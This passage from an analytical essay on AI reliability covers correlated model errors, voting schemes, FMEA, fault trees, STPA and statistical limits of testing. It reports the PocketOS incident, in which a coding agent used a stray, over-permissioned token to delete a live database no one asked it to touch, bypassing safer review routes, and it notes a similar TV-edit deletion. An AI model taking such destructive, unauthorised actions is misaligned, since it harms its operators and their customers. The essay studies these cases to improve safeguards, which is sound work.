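The calculation of the possible gain assumes that all of a problem's tests are equally hard. Some of the overlap may therefore come from hard tests that many programs fail for different reasons. This matters to a researcher looking for the cause, but the voter fails whether or not the programs share a reason for failing.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set and 42% in the other. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

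Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Two more accurate models can still fail together less often, because each makes fewer errors. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and share half of those errors, both fail on 15%. If two better models are each wrong on only 5% and share 80% of those errors, both fail on 4%.

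Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others without an answer key. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, directly measured how often two AI agents fail on the same task. In 6,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, two agents built on the same model worked one after the other, and fixed rules decided whether each had done its part correctly. One agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. On 90% of the tasks where either agent failed, the other failed too.

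In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 95%. Some of the overlap may have arisen because the second agent inherited the first one's mistakes. But in a separate test, agents on the same model that never saw each other's work still had more than 80% overlap.

Replacing one agent's model with another company's reduced the overlap from 90% to 79%. Switching to any different model reduced it, but choosing one from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. The models were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models.

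### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers sometimes express shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

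In two studies, panels of language models provided far fewer independent votes than they had members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models grading answers provided about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the models could raise the total to three. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models provided about 1.6 independent votes.

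The correlation between failures also determines whether asking one model several times helps. If a model fails 10% of tasks, a majority vote among three attempts cuts the error rate to 2.8% when the failures are random, but leaves it at 10% when the model always fails the same tasks.

A panel of models can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote the others. An owner who doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a vote, because it protects against picking a bad one.

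*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that voting protected against individual models' errors when three models read chemical hazard warnings from web pages. On substances with several warnings, the models failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 attempts, and their vote failed on 1 of 70. Voting did far better than the worst model but not clearly better than the best. The two weaker models never failed on the same attempt, though about three shared failures would be expected if their errors were independent. The study covered only nine substances, so this is weak evidence that their errors were unrelated.

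The one wrong vote happened because a server error removed one model's answer. The system then required the other two to agree, and one of them had missed a warning. The rule for combining answers is in series with the voters, so the system can't fail less often than that rule does. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a 5% failure rate in this rule would largely erase the panel's advantage over its middle model.

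### A million steps without an error

The best demonstration that voting can work for language models is a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small language model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

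MAKER calls the model separately for each move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer has come up three more times than any other, then passes the position from that answer to the next step. It discards any answer that is badly formatted or unusually long, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

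Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as a worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The right answer then gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model errs once in 1,000 answers, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion steps. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 99.9%, compared with 35% for a two-vote lead and practically zero without voting. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

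The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and for this task they nearly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times. A few steps in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without an error.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so MAKER could discard the rest of the history, including earlier mistakes that might have led to more. Each step has only one right answer under the strategy, so the system could count votes by matching identical replies. Because the steps are so alike and their answers are known, the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required lead in votes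 before starting.

Many practical tasks lack these features. Two good plans for repairing a program may share no lines, and an agent may not know the steps until it has begun. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough steps. But their result does show that a small error rate per step doesn't make failure on a very long task inevitable.

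### When all the copies share a mismatch

The strategy in MAKER's instructions works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the agents could follow it perfectly, agree on every move and still finish with the tower on the wrong peg. More voting would not help, because every agent would have the same faulty instructions.

Voting among copies of an AI system removes errors that differ between copies, but not errors they share. Suppose a shop's AI assistant relies on an old price list, which makes every copy wrong on the same 0.5% of requests. Each copy also makes random mistakes on 1% of the remaining requests. A single copy is wrong 1.5% of the time and a vote of three about 0.53%, but a vote of 100 is still wrong 0.5% of the time. Comparing the copies' answers doesn't reveal the pricing errors, because the copies all give the same old prices.

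A different model doesn't solve this problem if it reads the same price list. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approved an action by majority vote. When all three relied on one faulty source, they approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time if they had the same model label and 96.8% if the labels differed. Giving them separate sources reduced this to 6.7% and made them disagree much more often, which could alert an operator. The researchers programmed these faults into the simulation, so the figures show how a shared fault affects a majority vote but don't measure how real models behave.

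Similarly, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends using sensors that work on different principles. Low sun can dazzle two identical cameras at once, but not a radar. According to the paper, using different sensors can reduce shared weaknesses without eliminating them.

A checker for an AI system is most useful when it has evidence that the first system lacked. For example, a program that looks up the current price can catch an error that a second model with the same outdated price list would repeat. Pan and colleagues add that an extra agent with no new information may make the result worse by losing details as it passes the work on.

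Data backups need a similar separation. A second copy of a database protects against a broken disk, but not against an agent with permission to delete both copies.

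## How engineers list the ways a system can fail

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted a small company's live database, and the founder believed it had deleted the backups too. Engineers have several methods for finding such dangers in advance. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works up to the harm, while fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works down to its causes. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked.

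### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Most details of what the agent did come only from Crane.

On Friday 24 April, according to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to Railway, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses,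 and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database that customers relied on, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too, and quoted a line from Railway's documentation to that effect. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

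Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane said that Railway's tokens could not be narrower, but Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, though he concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating one. Crane also thought the recent backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says that they only looked unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered all the data in the database, and Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

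Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API, which programs use, erased the volume at once. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay and delayed the deletion of backups.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause because, as Pan and colleagues warn, a language model can produce a fluent account of its reasoning after the fact. The one rule the agent quoted about destructive commands covered only "git" commands, which manage versions of code, so it didn't clearly forbid deleting a storage volume.

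Abdelwahab partly blames a mismatch between Railway's API, which was built for engineers and their scripts, and the way AI agents use it. But agents had been using Railway for some time, and the delay on dashboard deletions shows that the company knew people delete things by mistake. By April 2026 Railway could easily have foreseen a mistaken deletion through the API, so the instant deletion was a design flaw.

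### Working up from the parts

An FMEA usually goes like this:

1. List the parts of the system and what each one should do.
2. For each part, list its failure modes, the particular ways in which it can fail.
3. Work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system and to people.
4. Record the likely causes, the signs that would reveal the failure, and the controls that might prevent or limit it.
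5. Rank the failure modes, deal with the worst, and repeat the analysis when the system changes.

A short FMEA of PocketOS's arrangements, looking only at parts that fail, might have contained these rows:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging login details | They don't match what the service expects | The task stops | Error message | Test them after every change |
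| AI agent | It deletes the wrong volume | PocketOS loses live records | The service stops working | Require a person's approval |
| API token | It expires | Automatic jobs stop | Rejected requests | Renew it in advance |
| Railway's API | It deletes a volume other than the one requested | A customer loses data | The log doesn't match the request | Test the deletion command |
| Backup | The copy is unreadable | PocketOS can't restore its records | A trial restore fails | Practise restoring |

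Many teams rank the rows by a risk priority number, which is the product of three scores from 1 to 10. The scores rate each failure mode's severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where a high score means people are unlikely to notice the problem in time. Suppose a team gives the wrong deletion 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, for a product of 60, and gives the login problem 4, 5 and 4, for a product of 80. If the team works down the list, it will fix the login problem before the deletion, even though the deletion could destroy the business.

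But the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4 without necessarily being two and a half times as bad. Suppose the deletion's severity of 10 stands for a loss of $1 million and its occurrence score of 2 means one task in 100,000, while the login problem's severity of 4 stands for a loss of $100 and its occurrence score of 5 means one task in 1,000. The average loss per task is then $10 for the deletion and 10 cents for the login problem, even though the deletion has the lower risk priority number.

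A team can avoid the worst of this by sorting the rows by severity first and using the other scores only to order failures of similar severity. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. This method uses real quantities, but someone has to know them. They add that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A short record may therefore contain no catastrophes, and an average taken from it would be far too low.

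### Working down from the accident

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one accident, called the top event, and asks what would have to happen for it to occur. The analyst repeats the question for each answer until the answers are simple enough to estimate or fix. An "and" gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an "or" gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough.

For PocketOS, the top event might be the permanent loss of its live records. That happens only if all three of these conditions hold:

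- Railway receives a command to delete the volume. Any one of these causes is enough:
  - the agent makes a mistake
  - an engineer makes a mistake
  - an attacker uses a stolen token
- Nobody cancels the deletion in time.
- Nobody can restore the records from a copy.

Suppose that in a given year the three causes have independent chances of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995), or about 3.5%. Suppose also that a 48-hour delay gives the owner a 95% chance of cancelling in time, and that separate backups work 98% of the time. Multiplying along the "and" gate gives the chance of a permanent loss:

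| Arrangement | Chance of permanent loss in a year |
|---|---|
| Instant deletion, backups erased with the volume | 3.5% |
| 48-hour delay, backups erased with the volume | 0.17% |
| Instant deletion, separate backups | 0.07% |
| 48-hour delay, separate backups | 0.0035% |

The first row is the arrangement that Crane thought PocketOS had. One command could remove both the volume and the backups, so an analyst who assumed that they fail independently would have put PocketOS in the third row and underestimated the risk by a factor of fifty.

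The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar trap in an aircraft. The manufacturer of its lithium-ion batteries calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also cut off power to the system that was supposed to clear the smoke.

Khlaaf, who doubts that failure rates suit software, also rejects FMEA and fault trees for AI because studying the parts misses behaviour that emerges from the whole. Khlaaf would start from system-level methods such as the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Nobody had measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 deletes the wrong volume, so any occurrence score would have been a guess. But a team can write down that an agent could delete the wrong volume, and ask what would happen next, without knowing the failure rate.

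### Looking for unsafe commands

Some accidents happen even though every part works, and Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control starts from this fact. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars ashore. An FMEA of the device might have covered a failure to stop a thief, but no part failed in this case.

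The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For PocketOS, one loss is that rental companies can't find their bookings, and a hazard is that the live records have no restorable copy. Engineers then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which here is that a restorable copy must always exist.

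In the second step, the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. PocketOS's developers instruct the agent, the agent sends commands to Railway's API, and the API controls the volume. Feedback should travel the other way, including which environment a volume belongs to and whether a deletion is pending.

The third step looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the deletion of a volume:

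| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | A former customer's personal data stay in storage |
| Somebody gives the wrong command | The agent deletes a volume that the live service uses |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes an old volume before copying its data |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The waiting period ends before the owner notices |

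The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, group the possibilities under four headings. The controller may behave wrongly, it may receive wrong feedback or none, its command may not arrive, or the thing it controls may respond wrongly. At PocketOS, the second heading raises the question of whether the agent would have received any sign that the volume was in live use before the data disappeared. Crane says the API gave no such warning.

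STPA also finds three dangers that the FMEA table missed. The token worked, but it allowed far more than its job required. The API carried out an authorised request immediately. The same command also removed the backups from view, as Railway had designed it to. None of these dangers involves a broken part. A good FMEA team might well have listed them anyway, so the methods differ partly in emphasis. But a team that asks only how a token can fail is likely to list its expiry and overlook its excessive permissions.

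Leveson and Thomas, the leading advocates of STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Longer lists aren't necessarily better, however. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives more concrete evidence from a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, had they been discovered earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, though the estimate is Google's own and depends on hindsight.

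### Whether the loss was inevitable

Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that failures at Cursor and Railway had made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". The incident is poor evidence that the deletion was inevitable, because PocketOS would have kept its database that day if the token had covered only the staging environment, or if the API had delayed the deletion as the dashboard did.

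The claim is more plausible for all the companies that give agents such tokens, taken together. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each independently has a 0.1% chance a year that an agent deletes its live data. The expected number of deletions is then ten a year, and at least one is practically certain. A 48-hour delay doesn't change the number of mistakes. But if owners cancel 95% of the deletions in time, the expected number of permanent losses falls to one every two years, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 39%.

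PocketOS would almost certainly have been among the 95%, since Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Other owners may not notice so quickly, and a 2021 outage at Google shows how even a much longer delay can fail to prevent harm. Google had a program that reduced the computing resources reserved for a service if the service wasn't using them. The program received far too low a figure for one critical service and calculated a drastic cut. Google's system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it didn't notify anyone that a cut was pending. A significant outage followed when the cut took effect.

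Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that the program did what its designers intended. Engineers had paid close attention to how it calculated a cut but much less to the information it received. A delay before deletion also needs a warning that reaches someone who can act. Taking the data out of service immediately while keeping a copy provides that warning because the owner's software stops working, but leaving everything running until the deadline does not.

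Railway's 48-hour delay also applies only to the kinds of deletion it was built for. An agent with the database password could erase the records inside a volume without deleting the volume, which wouldn't trigger the delay.

### Versions for AI

Pan and colleagues adapted FMEA to AI systems by sorting failures into four levels. PocketOS's case fits the first three well:

| Level | Examples of what can go wrong | At PocketOS |
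|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Wrong predictions, outdated documents, faulty tools | The login details didn't match |
| Operational loop | Wrong choice of tool, skipped checks, late requests for help | The agent didn't check what used the volume |
| Agentic conduct | Unauthorised or irreversible actions | The agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete |
| Network and governance | Errors that spread between agents, weak oversight of the group | Hardly applies, since only one agent took part |

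Their AI-FMEA gives typical causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action. The warning signs include an agent that tries to get login credentials or run a destructive command. The controls include minimal permissions, confirmation by a person and an independent check on every action. This describes the PocketOS incident almost perfectly, but the paper came out after the incident and cites Railway's account of it, so it didn't predict what happened.

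The table sensibly omits scores for severity, occurrence and detection, since Pan and colleagues hold that incident reports without a count of use can show causes but not rates. They advise describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account". PocketOS had written rules for its agent, but the token in the file gave the agent the account owner's authority.

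Researchers have applied STPA to AI too. Mylius found that the companies building the most advanced models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their published safety frameworks, but no systematic method of searching for hazards. In a trial analysis of an AI agent inside such a company, STPA identified causes including software bugs, missing feedback, commercial pressure and staff without enough authority to act. Mylius compared the results with a safety argument that was never meant to be exhaustive, so the extra causes don't show how much STPA would add to a thorough analysis. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found them, and recommends a small trial before any company adopts STPA widely.

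In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned the results of an STPA into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, which reveals the appointment even though nobody attacked the system and every tool worked.

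The analysis starts with what each person values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues value prompt news, so another loss is a delay in telling them. The researchers derived two rules from these losses. An email must not contain anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. Software outside the model checks each action against four lists: actions it always blocks, actions it requires, actions it allows without asking, and actions that need the user's confirmation.

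Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent, its tools and its messages. A program searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found a leak when there were no rules. With the rules in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result is stronger evidence than a test on examples, but it holds only for the modelled tools. It also depends on the data being labelled correctly, because the rule lets the appointment through if the calendar wrongly marks it as public.

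An enforced rule also has to cover every route to the action. Railway had built safer ways for agents to use its platform, including an assistant that holds destructive changes for the user to review. The agent at PocketOS bypassed them by sending a command directly to the API. A check on the agent's approved tools wouldn't have stopped that command, but a delay inside the API would have applied however the command arrived.

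### When the list is incomplete

None of these methods can prove that its list is complete. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, by Lin and Zhang (2025), divides AI failures into 11 layers, from computer hardware and power supplies up to groups of agents. Its summary of typical failures includes voltage surges and overheating, which are missing from Pan and colleagues' table, but omits excessive permissions, which the table includes. Each list would help a team notice failures it had overlooked.

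STPA comes closest to completeness because its four ways a command can be unsafe are meant to cover any command. But it considers only the commands on the analyst's diagram. Crane says that PocketOS didn't know the token could delete volumes, so its diagram would probably have had no arrow from the coding agent to the live database. A faultless analysis of that diagram could still have missed the accident. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios that makes gaps easier to spot within what the diagram covers, but someone still has to discover connections missing from it, such as the one the stray token created.

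AI could make the search take less work, as Mylius suggests, by working through the many small questions that STPA raises. But the AI tool is then another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards including a report being emailed with known errors still in it, and a doctored system description steering the analysis.

Making an action reversible protects against causes that nobody listed. In the fault tree, the delay applies to every deletion command, no matter who sent it or why. Suppose the analyst overlooked a fourth cause with a 1% chance a year, and the backups disappear with the volume. If deletion is instant, the true chance of permanent loss is 4.4% instead of the estimated 3.5%. With the delay, it is 0.22% instead of 0.17%. The estimate is too low by about the same proportion in both cases, but the delay reduces the error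 from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.05.

Limiting severity works similarly. If a token can reach only one test project, the worst anyone can do with it is destroy that project, whether that is a confused agent, a careless engineer or a thief. Designers need to foresee which actions could be disastrous, and there are far fewer of these than reasons someone might take them. Abdelwahab's version of the principle is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

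However, someone has to build these limits in beforehand. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. Keeping deleted data for 48 hours makes deletion reversible, but it takes storage and delays the erasure of personal information that a customer wants gone.

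Some actions can't be reversed. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment, but the calendar agent can't take back an email that colleagues have read, so the check has to happen before the agent sends it.

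## What testing and field records can prove

A delay before deletion limits the damage from an AI agent's mistake, but the agent's owner will also want to know how often it makes one. The owner can test the agent before deploying it and record its failures afterwards. For most systems, tests and records can show that failures are rare, but not that they will never happen.

A few systems are small enough to test completely. A program that adds two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all. An agent that reads English has far too many possible inputs for that. A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, but it shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification itself can be flawed. For example, Ariane 5's guidance computer shut itself down as its specification required.

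### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through n trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. We look for the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

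p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure could still fail on as many as 1% of tasks. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce 300 successes in a row less than 5% of the time.

The rule also works for hours or miles. The 3 becomes 4.74 if the system fails once during the test, 6.30 if it fails twice and 7.75 if it fails three times.

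The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the trials resemble real use. The last assumption is often the hardest to meet. Suppose one in 1,000 of a shop's customers writes to its AI assistant in Welsh, the assistant always fails them, and the testers use only English. After a million tests without a failure, the rule puts the failure rate below three in a million. The real rate is at least one in 1,000, and more tests in English wouldn't reveal it.

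### One failure in a billion hours

Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need about three billion hours without such an error to support that figure. That would take one aircraft flying nonstop about 342,000 years, or 10,000 aircraft about 34 years. Engineers would have to restart the test if they changed the design.

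Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. Engineers who combine several moderately reliable programs to reach the target of one failure in a billion hours would have to show that the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But a shared fault that stops all three once in ten million hours would make the system a hundred times worse than the target. Ruling out shared failures at the target rate takes as many hours as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs had already given good reason not to assume independence.

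Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), where they considered what a clean record should lead us to expect. Suppose we begin by treating every constant hazard rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million hours.

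That starting point is pessimistic because it treats very high hazard rates as no less likely than low ones. Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, so they can reasonably start with more confidence. But if they trust it for a billion hours after testing it for a thousand, nearly all of that trust comes from what they believed at the start. Littlewood and Strigini thought the other available evidence, such as a careful development process or good results from similar products, was too weak to justify that much trust.

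These arguments show a limit on what anyone can demonstrate about a system's reliability, not on how reliable it can be. A program may well run for a billion hours without failing even though nobody could have shown in advance that it would.

### Why people trust airliners

Modern airliners are more reliable than the tests before their certification could have shown. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that catastrophic failures are extremely rare, but argues that the tests are too short to establish this and depend on judgments about what matters. Engineers who fire dead birds into a jet engine, for instance, have to decide how many birds to use, how large they should be and how fast the engine should be turning.

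Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for many millions of hours. When one of those crashed, investigators usually found out why, and the manufacturer corrected the problem in the others. Engineers can therefore predict the new aircraft's reliability mainly from the record of the old ones.

Some of the lessons came from accidents nobody could reasonably have predicted. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to open a small flap and let the pressure out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up. Downer calls such accidents "rational" because they happen when a well-supported engineering belief turns out to be wrong. Tests can't rule them out, since engineers design the tests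 using the same beliefs.

This is a convincing account, though it means that some of the knowledge came from people's deaths. It also requires a great deal of flying. If 5,000 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year, they need 200 years to reach three billion hours, so one model's record can't show that it meets the FAA's target. Engineers also have to count the records of its predecessors, which they can do only if the designs are similar enough. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are far fewer and differ more from one another. The 737 MAX crashes showed that even in aviation, changing a familiar design can make an old record misleading.

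### Deaths in crashes with robotaxis

Robotaxi companies had no earlier driverless cars with decades of service to learn from. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating that would take about 11 billion miles.

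Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure assumes no deaths, and people had died in crashes involving the cars.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any. In January 2025, a person driving a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that killed a man and involved an empty Waymo car, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver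 fled.

The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. A vehicle hit a man who was crossing the street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo car, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo car had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour and that police said nobody was at fault. This crash happened after the 271.3 million miles were driven and outside the five areas, so the record to June contains two fatal crashes.

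| Fatal crashes counted | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| One | 1.75 | 435 million |
| Two | 2.32 | 578 million |

With two fatal crashes, the observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the national rate. But the upper bound is more than twice the national rate, so the record doesn't show that Waymo's cars meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. To meet it, the cars would have to drive another 307 million miles without a fatal crash. At the observed rate, we would expect about two more fatal crashes in that distance, and each would increase the number of miles required.

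The standard is somewhat unfair to Waymo, however, because the national figure counts deaths and the table counts cars. If a five-car pile-up kills one person, the national figure goes up by one, but five cars have been in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, provides a better comparison. It found that human drivers in cities where Waymo operates were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

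At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, with a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo's record therefore falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The comparison may also be biased in Waymo's favor, because about a fifth of the human drivers' crashes in the study were on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, but none of Waymo's were. The human rate on the slower streets that Waymo uses could be lower than 2.2.

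Waymo could also object to counting crashes that other people caused. If we count only deaths that a Waymo car appears to have caused, there are none, and the upper bound falls to 1.10. But we would also have to remove deaths that other people caused from the human figure, which would fall below 1.09. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

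### Injuries and other crashes

Less serious crashes are common enough to give much firmer results. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% figure is based on about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected. The 95% figure is based on only about three, compared with 58 expected, and those three probably include the two fatal crashes. With so few crashes, the true reduction in serious injury or death could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

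With 180 crashes, the choice of human benchmark affects the result much more than chance does. Waymo takes police records from the counties where it operates, adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police records for whole urban areas and made neither adjustment. The last column of this table adds the allowance for unreported crashes to their figures.

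| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Human drivers, from Teoh and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

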